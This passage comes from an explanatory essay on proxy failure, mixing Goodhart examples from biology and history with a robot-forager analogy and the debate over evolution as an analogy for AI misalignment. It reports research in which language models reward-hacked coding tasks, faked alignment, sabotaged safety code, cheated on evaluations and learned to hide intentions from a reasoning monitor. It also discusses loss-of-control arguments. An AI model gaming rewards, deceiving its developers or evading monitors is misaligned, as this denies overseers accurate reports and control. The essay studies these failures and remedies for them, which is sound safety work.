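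They argue that this changes little, because if similar outcomes are either all possible or all impossible, a group is no more attainable than any of its members. This is the weakest step in the argument. The group "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" contains a huge number of records, and a capable agent could probably reach one of them in almost any environment. If *p* is close to 1, the bound in the example is only 2.3 bits. The argument is stronger if good outcomes have no simple description and differ in many independent ways, which is roughly what people mean when they call human values complex.

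The theorem also assumes that the designer's wishes are independent of what is possible. But people may have come to value things their world can provide, in which case some simple goals would be safer than the bound implies.

Another objection is that the model leaves out rewards for the actions themselves, as when an agent learns to imitate people. It also assumes that the agent finds the best possible policy for its proxy and that the designer never corrects the proxy afterwards. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on updating the objective during use. They leave open what happens with systems whose training has ended, which include most AI products, because such systems may not be maximising anything.

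Anyone who accepts all the assumptions and expects *p* to be tiny must also accept that a designer with a fixed objective has to limit what the agent can do. Someone who thinks values generalise well, or that designers will keep correcting the objective, can accept the theorem and still expect capable agents to be useful. According to the paper's abstract, the results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial methods, but the theorem supports this only where its assumptions hold.

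### When to continue and when to stop

Optimising harder is fairly safe when the proxy's largest errors don't depend on the true objective and are small compared with the differences in it. It is also safer when nothing left out of the proxy competes with it for resources, or when the designer could accept the omitted things at their lowest level. She can't learn any of this from the proxy's average accuracy, so she has to look at the items a hard search would select.

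Random sampling is a slow way to do this. If one item in a thousand has perfume on it, she would have to examine about 3,000 random items for a 95% chance of finding a perfumed one. She can instead let the robot search 3,000 items for the strongest smell, somewhere harmless, and weigh the food in the item it picks. This has the same 95% chance of exposing the perfume, and she weighs only one item. Kwa and colleagues used the same principle when they searched for high-scoring inputs.

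She can also draw a Goodhart curve by running the robot at several levels of pressure, say 10, 100 and 1,000 items, and weighing the food each time. In the perfume example, the average falls from 1.6 to 0.8 between 100 and 1,000 items. With 40 trials at each level, she would usually notice this drop, because it would typically be nearly three times its standard error. If the curve is still rising at 1,000 items, she can't tell from it what would happen at a million, so she should not let the robot search much harder in use than it did in the test.

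While the robot trains, she should also track how far its behaviour has moved from where it started, and what has happened to things the proxy omits, such as the trees. If smell keeps rising while food stays level, further optimisation takes effort and adds risk for no benefit. If equal changes in behaviour raise the proxy less and less, Karwowski and colleagues' rule gives a reason to stop even before food begins to fall.

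Neth suggests stopping when things get worse, which requires knowing only whether the true objective is rising or falling. But he points out that this can be hard to know, because some effects are delayed and some changes have other causes. A robot that strips an orchard may bring in record harvests for a year before the trees die. When the damage would be slow to appear or impossible to undo, the designer has to set the limit in advance, and the 10% to 44% of reward that agents lost to early stopping may be an acceptable loss.

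## Noticing the divergence and correcting the signal

Setting a limit in advance reduces the damage, but a designer whose robots work for years also has to find out when smell has stopped leading to food, and then decide what to reward instead. The change can come from outside, as when somebody spills perfume, or from the reward itself, because an agent rewarded for smell has a reason to make perfume.

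### How using a proxy makes it worse

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, by John, Caldwell, McCoy and Braganza, begins with a case from Hanoi. In 1902 French colonial officials feared bubonic plague and offered a reward for every dead rat. Rat catchers delivered more and more, with no apparent effect on the number living underground. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, officials asked for tails instead and opened the scheme to all residents at one cent a tail. People soon noticed tailless rats in the city, perhaps because catchers had released them to breed. Some residents bred rats at home. When the government ended the programme, the breeders released their worthless rats and the rat population surged.

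John and colleagues describe such cases with four terms.

| Term | Meaning | Hanoi | Robot forager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whatever rewards or selects | The colonial government | The designer and her training procedure |
| Goal | What the regulator is trying to bring about | Fewer rats | Food eaten |
| Proxy | What the regulator measures instead | Tails delivered | Smell |
| Agent | Whatever the regulator rewards or selects | Residents | The policies that training chooses among |

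The term *proxy failure* refers to a divergence between the proxy and the goal, whether or not the agents intend it. Residents of Hanoi deliberately bred rats to collect a bounty, but a policy that leads an agent to perfume instead of its goal involves no plan to cheat anyone. Training selects that policy because it scores well.

According to John and colleagues, a pressure towards failure arises under two conditions: the regulator's feedback depends on the proxy and matters to the agents, and the agents can raise the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal. In Hanoi, killing a rat raised the proxy and served the goal. Blocking a sewer might have reduced the number of rats but earned nothing, and breeding rats earned money while making the problem worse. If it takes an hour to catch a rat and 20 minutes of work to raise one, a resident who wants the money will raise rats.

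They expect the pressure to be greater when more is at stake and when the system is more complex, since a complex system probably has more ways to raise the proxy with little effort. They acknowledge that the claim about complexity still needs rigorous testing. The pressure also makes this kind of failure more likely than chance changes in the environment would. For example, hardly anyone had a reason to farm rats until the government started paying for their tails.

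### What keeps a proxy useful

Proxies under pressure do not always fail. Some are hard to fake because the goal produces them, and biologists call these *index signals*. Others become inflated but remain informative. If every student's grade rises by ten points, an employer can still tell who did best. A regulator may also tolerate some error when a better measurement would cost more than the error does.

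In economists' models, the more an imperfect measure can be distorted, the less strongly it should be rewarded. John and colleagues cite this as the reason so many companies pay fixed wages instead of paying for measured performance. Like stopping a robot's training early, a fixed wage gives up some of the benefit of optimisation to avoid its side effects.

Pressure on the regulator can also limit the failure. Suppose a company wants profit, so it judges its sales department by revenue, and the department judges its staff by the number of calls they make. Staff can raise that number by hanging up early. Revenue then falls, which gives the department's managers a reason to change the measure. If they don't, the company may go bankrupt. John and colleagues call this chain of constraints a *proxy cascade*.

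The constraint works only for failures that reduce profit. A company that pollutes a river at no cost to itself can stay in business indefinitely. Even when the constraint works, it may do so by destroying the whole system. In some birds, females' preferences have produced male ornaments so burdensome that they may increase the species' risk of extinction.

### Sensory traps in mating

In a *sensory trap*, one animal produces a cue that another responds to for a different reason, usually to find food or avoid danger. Proctor (1991) described an example in the water mite *Neumania papillator*. Females wait for small crustaceans called copepods and grab at the vibrations these make in the water. A courting male makes similar vibrations by trembling his legs. The female turns towards him and often seizes him, and he then deposits packets of sperm near her. Hungry females responded to males more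 often than well-fed ones did, which suggests that they took the vibrations as a sign of food.

The male produces the cue without the food it normally indicates, much as perfume does. Males that imitate copepods better may leave more offspring, so selection can improve the imitation, which doesn't happen with spilled perfume. Females can't ignore the vibrations without missing real prey. They may also lose little by the mistake, since they need to mate anyway, so a sensory trap is not always an evolutionary trap.

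Animals can also respond to the cue differently depending on the context. Males of some Mexican freshwater fish have a yellow band on the tail that looks like a worm, and females bite at it. In *Evidence that sensory traps can evolve into honest signals*, Macías Garcia and Ramírez (2005) found that where the band was most developed, females had become less inclined to treat it as food but still responded to it in courtship. They argue that the band came to indicate a male's quality because it burdens the males that have it.

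A second check can also help. Males of the spider *Pisaura mirabilis* offer females prey wrapped in silk, but some wrap up worthless remains instead. The silk hides the contents until the female tries them. Albo, Winther and colleagues found in *Worthless donations* (2011) that females accepted the worthless parcels but ended the mating sooner, so the male transferred less sperm.

### The proxy treadmill

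When a regulator changes a proxy in response to an exploit, agents may exploit the new one too. John and colleagues call this arms race the *proxy treadmill*, a term McCoy and Haig introduced in 2020 for a conflict between mothers and embryos.

Early in pregnancy, a mother's body may end the pregnancy if the embryo seems unlikely to survive. One of the original cues for this was luteinising hormone. In primates and horses, embryos evolved the ability to produce chorionic gonadotropin, a hormone that mimics it. Mothers then evolved to require more of the signal and embryos to produce more, until embryos were producing the enormous amounts that mothers now require. Embryos also acquired mutations that changed the hormone's structure, including some that made it last longer in the blood. Researchers reconstructed this history from genes and physiology, since nobody observed it.

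The treadmill typically makes signals unstable and more elaborate, and leads agents to produce more and more of them. John and colleagues see the same effects in universities, where grades rise, admissions officers start to consider extracurricular activities, and applicants then collect those too. They also retell an old joke, which they say is probably untrue, about a Soviet factory that made millions of flimsy nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and a single enormous nail when they rewarded weight instead. The joke shows how little a new measure may help.

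A poor proxy can also survive because anyone who abandons it while others keep it is at a disadvantage. Princeton University tried to stop its grades from rising, but other universities did not follow. Students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy.

Few people may have a reason to report the problem. In a commentary on the article, Watve points out that journals gain prestige from citations, researchers gain it from publishing in prestigious journals, and funders avoid having to read the research. Each group benefits when the others rely on the measure.

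### Heuristics, diversity and the authors' response

One of the 20 commentaries published with the article compares proxies to heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to make decisions. Heuristics also rely on proxies, but feedback isn't what makes them fail. The commentary suggests this may be because regulator and agent share the same goal when a heuristic works well. A tourist who picks the restaurant with the longest queue is using the queue as a proxy for good food. The rule can mislead her, but her choice doesn't make the rule less reliable. If enough tourists followed it, a restaurant might pay people to queue outside, and the rule would then be subject to the pressure John and colleagues describe.

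In *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) respond to the commentaries. They are unsure whether the point about heuristics belongs in their framework, but they accept that their definition of proxy failure was too narrow for some of the other examples. They now distinguish *open* failure, in which a proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to its use, from *closed* failure, in which optimising for the proxy makes it worse.

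The distinction matters because relying on the proxy more may still help when a failure is open, but tends to do more harm when it is closed. The commentator Szocik argued that quotas for women and minorities in positions of power do not end sexism and racism. Braganza and colleagues reply that most of his arguments show only that quotas are incomplete, which is compatible with using them more widely. They accept that a backlash, or a false impression that the problem is solved, would be a closed failure.

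They also reject the idea that every system has one correct goal, so whether a proxy has failed depends on whose goal it was supposed to serve. When a drug raises a person's dopamine, for example, the dopamine system has in a sense succeeded, although the person is worse off.

Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* that a varied and changing set of proxies limits the harm. The brain has separate circuits for eating, drinking and mating, each directed at a different proxy for evolutionary fitness. An animal that balances these proxies does better than one that pursues any of them to excess, as in addiction. The researchers make a similar argument about groups, citing evidence that people solve problems better when they work alone for a while and then compare solutions than when they communicate constantly.

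Most of their evidence is by analogy, and they do not measure how much diversity is enough. Their argument is also in some tension with the original article, which argues that consistent choices imply a single scale for ranking the options. A robot can measure smell, colour and sugar separately, but it still has to choose one patch, and the way it combines the measurements becomes a proxy itself.

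### Divergence in current AI systems

The first sign that an AI system is exploiting its reward is often a high score, which is also the expected sign of success. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a language model information about ways to exploit coding tasks, then trained it on some of the company's real training tasks that they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to earn the reward without doing the tasks.

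The model also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. The researchers had supplied the exploits and chosen vulnerable tasks, so this figure is not an estimate of how often sabotage happens in ordinary training. The experiment still shows that the harm from a flawed reward can extend well beyond the tasks where the flaw is.

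Cheating also makes a model's abilities harder to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depend on how METR scores cheating.

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It solves 45 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 35.

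| Treatment of cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 45 of 100, or 45% |
| Leave those attempts out | 45 of 80, or 56% |
| Count it as success | 65 of 100, or 65% |

The model's time horizon is below eight hours if cheating counts as failure and above eight hours otherwise. None of the three rules for scoring cheating is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating can overstate its ability, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks it can't do. Both the cheating rate and the time horizon are needed to know what the model will accomplish in honest use.

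The test itself may also be at fault. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of flawed tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems used to compare coding models. Flawed tests can raise scores by accepting wrong answers or lower them by rejecting correct ones. Suppose the tests for 20 of 100 tasks reject every correct solution. A model that submits only correct solutions can then score at most 80, so a score of 90 is suspicious because the model must have passed at least ten of the flawed tasks in some other way.

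### Why a check loses value once it is trained on

A designer who discovers that smell is misleading might add a colour sensor. She can use its readings to check on the robot or add them to the reward, but she can't get the full benefit of both.

Suppose smell equals food plus normally distributed noise, as in the earlier search example, and colour equals food plus separate noise of the same size. The robot picks the best of 1,000 items. The table shows the average readings for the item it picks.

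| Robot chooses by | Smell | Colour | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell alone | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Smell plus colour | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

When the robot chooses by smell alone, the colour reading is right on average, so the designer can see how much smell exaggerates by comparing its reading of 4.6 with the colour reading of 2.3. When the robot chooses by both, she gets more food, but it now selects for errors in colour as well as smell. Both sensors then read 4.0, which is too high, and she can't detect the error by comparing them. The extra food may justify using both, but she then needs a new check.

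A learner trained against a monitor may learn to hide its misbehaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used one language model to read another's written reasoning and look for signs of reward hacking. This worked much better than looking only at what the model did. But when they trained the model against the monitor too strongly, it learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning while continuing to exploit the tasks, so the monitor detected less cheating than there was.

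The Anthropic study found a similar gap after researchers gave the misbehaving model safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary chats. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

A check can also become less reliable when nobody trains on it directly. Suppose a designer has 20 equally good versions of a robot, and each check has random error with a standard deviation of one unit of food. If she keeps the version with the best result, that result will exceed the version's true performance by about 1.9 units on average. If she repeats this for every update, she is optimising the robot for the check, though more slowly than training would. She can limit the damage by checking rarely, or by keeping a second check that she does not use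 to choose between versions.

### Comparing the remedies

The main remedies depend on different assumptions, so a designer has to know which of them hold in her case.

| Remedy | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A held-out measure of the true objective | She can measure the objective on a sample and keep the results out of training and selection | The results influence training, or the measure shares the proxy's errors |
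| Several proxies | Their errors are largely independent | One exploit raises all of them |
| Periodic replacement | She can replace a signal faster than agents learn to exploit it | Agents learn faster, or old exploits still work |
| A slower check on real outcomes | Failures affect those outcomes, and the system survives them | The check comes too late or misses small failures |

**Held-out measures.** In another commentary on *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, Sadri and Paknezhad describe how drug development largely dropped its final check. Researchers used to consider how strongly a molecule binds to a particular protein, but they made the final selection by its observed effects on the whole organism. Later, binding strength largely replaced those observations. Although this approach has dominated for about four decades, they report that it produced only 9.4%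 of approved small-molecule drugs. That percentage alone doesn't show that the approach works less well per attempt, since it also depends on how many drugs came from older methods and how much work went into each approach.

The 2026 comparison of reward-design methods gives more direct evidence for held-out measures. People who watched videos of the simulated humanoids noticed unnatural movement that the benchmark had scored highly, because they used information that was not in the score. A held-out set of tasks scored in the same way would have missed the problem, even if the researchers had kept it secret.

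The held-out measure for the robot might be the weight of food from randomly chosen trips. She should choose the trips after they have ended, so that the robot cannot behave differently on the ones she will inspect.

**Several proxies.** How much a designer gains from more proxies depends on how related their errors are. Suppose *k* proxies each have an error variance of 1, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. If she averages them, the remaining error variance is

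ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

Averaging four proxies with independent errors reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.25. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging four reduces the variance only to about 0.63, and adding more proxies can't bring it below 0.5. For example, a second smell sensor helps with electrical noise, which is independent in each sensor, but not with perfume, which affects both.

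How she combines them matters too. Suppose the figs score 9 for smell and 8 for colour, and a strong perfume spill scores 20 for smell and 0 for colour. If the robot adds the scores, it prefers the perfume by 20 to 17. If it uses the lower of the two, it prefers the figs by 8 to 0, and stronger perfume makes no difference. But this rule makes the robot pass over ripe fruit with no scent, and scented wax figs would still fool it.

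Researchers often judge animal welfare by stress hormones such as cortisol, which can rise with pleasant excitement as well as with fear. Commentators who study animal welfare are optimistic that a few carefully chosen measures of different aspects of welfare could become stable, without endless correction. This is plausible for cows, which gain nothing by faking a measurement, but less so for a farm whose income depends on the results.

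Measures of the same thing can disagree widely, as the strict check and the model judge did in the 2026 experiments on models that had learned to choose option A. A developer who saw only one result would not have known how uncertain it was. Averaging the two results would hide that uncertainty, so it is better to report both and investigate why they disagree.

**Periodic replacement.** The designer can replace the signal regularly, but this helps less the faster the agent learns to exploit each new one. Suppose a robot brings in 8 units of food a day until it learns to exploit the current signal, and nothing afterwards. If the designer replaces the signal every 40 days and the robot takes 30 to find an exploit, she averages 6 units a day. If a more capable robot takes five days, she averages only one. To keep the average up, she has to invent signals faster as her robots improve.

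Replacing a signal doesn't necessarily produce a better one. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues describe a population of agents that play rock-paper-scissors against one another. If they all play rock, paper takes over, then scissors, then rock again, and the population never improves. A more varied population forces agents to find strategies that work against many opponents. Similarly, a designer who alternates between smell and colour may end up with a robot that has learned to exploit both. Using several different signals at once should make this harder, as long as no single trick works on all of them.

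Adding exceptions to the old signal is often the quickest repair, but it can leave the underlying problem unsolved. Ullman and Bridgers compare it to asking for a wish from a genie, who can find a loophole in every added condition. They point out that engineers may not notice they have specified the wrong goal, because people normally work out what others mean, while a machine that only maximises a stated score does not.

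Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes many systems as having two levels of optimisation, in which a fast inner process learns from plentiful signals that may be wrong and a slow outer process checks it by selecting on real outcomes such as death or bankruptcy. For example, a company's managers can plan far more efficiently than a market, but the market eventually eliminates companies whose plans lose too much money. The essay also discusses pain, which limits what people can decide to do to themselves. People who cannot feel pain often suffer serious injuries, even when they know the dangers.

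An outer check is good at removing disastrous signals but nearly useless for fine-tuning. Suppose a farmer tests two reward signals on separate groups of robots and compares the harvests. Each group's harvest varies from season to season with a standard deviation of 20% of the usual harvest. If one signal reduces the harvest by half, the difference will typically be at least twice its standard error after two seasons. If it reduces the harvest by 5%, this takes 128 seasons.

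It also works only if some options survive the failure. Bankruptcy can improve an economy because other companies survive, but a farmer with one orchard learns little from losing all its trees. If a failure would be irreversible, the designer has to run the outer check on a small scale, for example by letting a few robots work in one field for several seasons before she deploys the rest. She can then use the fast proxies to guide daily training and the harvest to decide which proxies to keep.

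### Repairing the signal

When the robot starts bringing in less food, the designer needs to know whether the robot or its surroundings changed. She can run a saved copy of last year's policy in this year's field. If the old policy brings in 8 units and the current one brings in 3, further training has probably made the robot worse, and she can go back to the old policy while she corrects the reward. If both bring in 3, the field has changed.

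She should then find out why the field changed. If someone spilled perfume by accident, she only needs to clean it up, or perhaps add a sensor that recognises perfume. If a neighbour is pouring perfume to lure the robots away, he may respond to a new sensor with a better imitation, so she may do better to remove what he gains by luring them.

Correcting the reward doesn't correct a policy already trained on the old one. She has to retrain the robot in fields where following the old signal earns less than finding food, then repeat the tests of what it has learned. If she found the problem by weighing the food and now adds that weight to the reward, she needs a different measure for the next check, such as the food's sugar content.

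MacDiarmid and colleagues found three measures that reduced the wider misbehaviour in language models: preventing the model from exploiting its training tasks, making its safety training more varied, and telling it during training that exploiting those tasks was acceptable. This third measure didn't stop the exploits, but the model misbehaved much less elsewhere, apparently because it no longer associated them with doing something wrong. That limits the damage when a developer hasn't found every flaw, but until somebody fixes the coding reward, it still reinforces bad work.

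## What the evolutionary cases show about trained systems

The mayflies on asphalt show that a cue can stop indicating what it once did. Some writers on AI safety draw a broader conclusion from human evolution. They argue that natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who want other things, so training an AI system on an objective may produce a system that pursues a different one.

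### The argument from evolution

The argument usually refers to *inclusive genetic fitness*, which adds an individual's own reproduction to the extra reproduction it brings about in relatives that carry the same genes. It has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more copies of their genes.
2. The survivors had drives that led to this result in their environment, such as a liking for sex, sweet food and their own children. They did not have the aim of spreading their genes.
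3. Contraception and abundant food later weakened the link between some of these drives and reproduction. People kept the drives and used their intelligence to satisfy them.
4. Long optimisation for one criterion therefore produced intelligent agents that do not pursue that criterion.
5. Training a neural network is also optimisation for a criterion, so it need not produce an agent that pursues it.

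Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an early version of this argument in *Thou Art Godshatter*. He points out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the 20th century, and that the brain produces sexual pleasure whether or not the act could lead to a child.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later essay, Yudkowsky calls human evolution the only known case of an outer optimisation process producing general intelligence. He adds that people's behaviour diverged from reproductive fitness only long after they began farming, when a burst of new technology changed many conditions at once. A trained system might likewise behave well for a long time and then suddenly stop.

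He also argues that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its goals will. If a robot expects figs in the south corner and finds none, it has a reason to change its belief. But if a robot wants strong smells, nothing at the perfume spill contradicts that goal, and nothing corrects it once training has ended.

Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* is a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir predicts that people who could move their minds onto computers would happily leave their DNA behind. He also cites breeding experiments that went wrong. Selecting insects for small populations produced insects that ate larvae, and selecting the hens that laid most in each coop produced bullies that made their neighbours lay less.

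Simplicia accepts these cases but thinks they would surprise only a breeder who had not considered what else the selection might favour. Breeders have also produced loyal dogs and meaty livestock. Both characters agree that an agent does not automatically come to want whatever its training rewards, but they disagree about whether a careful designer can predict what it will want.

### Whether fitness was the target

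Kaj Sotala objects to the first step of the argument. In his view, selection favours particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

Suppose a breeder wants light-coloured moths, and colour is set by one gene, of which each moth carries two copies. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one light and one dark, and 16 have two dark copies. He breeds all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each moth he breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene, the 120 light copies become 5,400, or 45 each, and the 80 dark copies become 2,600, or 32.5 each. These averages are the fitnesses of the light and dark versions, but the breeder's goal was light moths.

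Sotala thinks natural selection works the same way, with birds and weather in place of the breeder. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) gives his premise some support. It examines four major definitions of fitness and argues that under each, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

The traits that selection favours also change. When soot blackened English cities, selection began to favour dark peppered moths over light ones, and it switched back when the air became cleaner. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. The first bushes to evolve trunks shade their neighbours and spread, but once every plant has a trunk, they shade one another and all bear less fruit than before.

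A commenter under Sotala's post replied that the moths' colours were not arbitrary. The breeder chooses a colour and selects which moths reproduce to get it. In the wild, the surroundings determine which moths survive, and the colour follows from that. The commenter also thought a changing target made evolution more like reinforcement learning among several agents. A Go program that trains against copies of itself may earn reward with one tactic until the copies learn to counter it.

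Sotala answered that the Go program is always rewarded for winning, whereas selection can favour opposite traits in turn, as when bacteria gain and then lose the ability to make a toxin. The commenter replied that winning also takes very different forms against different opponents. The commenter seems to be right, because survival and reproduction explain why selection favoured light moths, then dark ones, then light ones again, just as winning explains the program's changes of tactic.

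Simplicia argues, much as Sotala does, that if we say a farmer breeds cows for milk and not for fitness, we should also say that evolution bred people to mate, hunt, gather and make allies. On this view, evolution got roughly what it selected for. But a designer chooses her objective before training starts. If she wanted her robot to seek food and it follows smell instead, being told that she was in effect selecting for following smell doesn't help her.

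### Contraception and the desire for children

Sotala is more convincing about contraception. Long before modern methods existed, people could limit their families by killing or neglecting infants. In one survey of births among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 ended in infanticide. So a desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because parents also had to want to keep them alive. Most people still have or want children. In a 2022 study that Sotala cites, 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted them.

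Family size has also long depended on circumstances. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have fewer than farmers, whose children can work. Sotala suggests that evolution gave people many desires and a way of weighing them, and that people with small families today may be weighing them much as foragers did.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* likewise calls people "somewhat" aligned with evolution, because passing on one's traits is the same as propagating one's genes. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, takes the opposite view in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, noting that people say they enjoy many other things, such as art and fine food.

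These positions are compatible. Someone who wants two children cares about something that selection favoured, but few people try to have as many surviving descendants as possible, as they would if they pursued fitness above all else. The 78% figure is evidence that people care about something selection favoured, not that they put fitness first. The commenter under Sotala's post accepted that the old drives persist and said the argument requires only that they now have different consequences.

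### Evolution and learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope accepts that people do not pursue fitness but denies that we can infer much about AI from this. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, from 2022, he argues that evolution influenced people's values only indirectly, by shaping how the brain learns and its reward circuitry, and that each person's values then formed through experience. He therefore thinks that learning within a lifetime is a closer comparison to training an AI than evolution is.

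One of his reasons is that training adjusts a network's connections directly, much as learning adjusts a brain, while evolution can only adjust genes, which influence the brain indirectly. Another is that the genome has far fewer parameters than a brain or a modern network. He also points out that billions of people have learned values in somewhat different circumstances, and scientists can study and experiment on learning as it happens, whereas the human species evolved only once, under conditions researchers know little about.

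As a rough estimate, Pope gave 60% of the weight to evidence from human learning, 4% to evolution, and the rest to other sources, such as economics and machine learning. He had not thought very deeply about these figures, and he later shifted a lot of weight towards results in machine learning.

He also argues that evolution could not have made people value fitness. Selection needs differences to work on, and since no ancestor had the concept, none could value it more than another did. Our ancestors could form concepts of food, pain and other people much more easily. A reader objected that some people value doing what is right, which even professional philosophers find mysterious. For similar reasons, it may be hard to give an AI that value.

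Pope argues that people don't simply pursue their own reward, because the values they learn differ from the reward that shaped them. He imagines a button that would stimulate someone's reward circuitry to the maximum but kill a beloved family member, and expects most people to refuse to press it. People's values are still clearly connected to their past experience. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs.

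Alex Turner makes the same comparison but notes that it has limits too, because brains and AI systems differ in structure and training. He thinks nearly every such difference is even greater between AI training and evolution. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a theory of the brain by Steve Byrnes that fits the comparison between brains and AI systems. In this theory, one system learns from experience, and a second, mostly hardwired system supplies the goals and rewards that guide the first.

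Turner also questions whether a designer should want an agent to pursue its reward at all. He sees reward as a tool for shaping how an agent thinks. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws, even though lifted paws aren't the goal. Similarly, if a robot's reward is smell, it is better for the robot to end up wanting food than wanting the smell.

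### Culture and the sharp left turn

Pope returned to the subject in 2023 with *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A *sharp left turn* is a hypothetical sudden jump in an AI's abilities during which the methods that kept its goals aligned stop working. Supporters of the idea point out that human abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards.

Pope attributes that growth to culture. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if people pass on only a ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers already spend most of their computing power on training the network itself, so he sees no comparable amount of lost learning that a system could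 start to retain. He still thinks rapid progress is possible in other ways, such as AI systems doing AI research.

He also disputes the contraception example, arguing that people today are new learners who acquire their values in a world that already contains contraceptives. They did not learn those values in the ancestral environment and then move to the modern one.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to the idea that a case stops being evidence once its mechanism is explained and found not to apply directly to AI. It argues that this standard would rule out most comparisons with past cases. A reply under the *Response* defends Pope with his example of a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers learn nothing about their own cars from these explosions. This is a fair point when the mechanism is absent from the second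 case, so the dispute depends on which mechanism made people depart from fitness.

Pope blames the evolutionary failures on a two-stage process in which evolution shapes a learner that then learns without supervision. Another reader thought such failures could occur without this process, because if many proxies fit the training data and most of them fail elsewhere, any selection process without a helpful bias will probably pick one that fails. Experiments support this reader at least in part, since the CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal in a single ordinary training process with a correct reward.

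### Two ways to match the parts

Much of the disagreement depends on which part of human history corresponds to training.

| In people | If evolution is the training process | If lifetime learning is the training process |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Training process | The designer's search for a reward and a learning method |
| Fitness | Reward | What the designer wants |
| Genes | The network's parameters | The code that sets up the network and its reward |
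| Reward circuitry | Part of the trained network | Reward |
| A brain during its lifetime | The trained network in use | The network in training |
| Learned values | Learned goals | Learned goals |
| Contraception | A trained network does badly on its own reward in a new setting | An old reward trains new networks in a new setting |

The middle column leads to Yudkowsky's conclusion. On that reading, contraception is a case of goal misgeneralisation, like the robot that was rewarded for food but learned to follow smell.

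In the right-hand column, contraception is a case of misspecification. Human reward circuitry favours sex, and people now learn from that reward in conditions where sex leads to children less often than it used to. The equivalent mistake is to reward a robot for smell and train it in a field that already contains perfume. A designer could avoid this mistake by correcting the reward. In the first case, she could leave the reward alone and vary the training fields.

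People's learned values differ from their reward, as the button example suggests, but still resemble what they found rewarding (right-hand column). This supports a milder expectation that an AI's goals may differ from its reward but are likely to have some recognisable connection with it.

Neither column fits every system. People keep learning all their lives, while developers often stop training a model before they release it. Such a model moves from training to a new setting, as in the middle column, but training adjusts its network directly, as in the right-hand column.

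### The modest claim

Sotala eventually separated two claims that he thought people often conflate. The modest one is that a drive or cue that served an objective in one environment may stop serving it in another. Sotala accepts this, and Pope in effect does too when he describes people's values as misaligned with their reward.

Evolution gives good evidence for the modest claim. The animal cases show it for cues, and contraception shows it for drives. But the keys-and-chests agents and the language models that learned to choose option A now provide more direct evidence, which does not depend on any comparison with evolution.

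More feedback isn't always enough to teach a system the intended goal. Simplicia argues that evolution gave people only sparse feedback, through how many copies of their genes survived, whereas AI developers can supply as much as they like. Dense feedback rules out many wrong goals, but the CoinRun agents had plenty of feedback and none of it distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the right-hand end of the level.

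### The strong claim

The strong claim is that a capable AI will, by default, depart so far from its training objective that its behaviour becomes unrecognisable. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a version of this claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book argues that building superhuman AI will, by default, lead to people losing control of it.

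*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses evolution to argue that we can predict little about what a mind will want in new conditions from knowing how selection or training shaped it. In the paraphrase Hanson (2025) gives in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, it would likewise have been very hard to predict that people would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, objects that it uses this analogy in place of evidence and offers no theory that data could refute.

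If people do not pursue fitness, then optimising for a criterion does not always produce agents that pursue it, but one case can't show how often it fails to. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that such agents always abandon the criterion and that they do so half the time. A single case of abandonment is twice as likely under the first hypothesis, so it raises the probability of that hypothesis from 50% to about 67%. This assumes that human evolution matches AI training perfectly and that people have abandoned the criterion completely, and both assumptions are doubtful.

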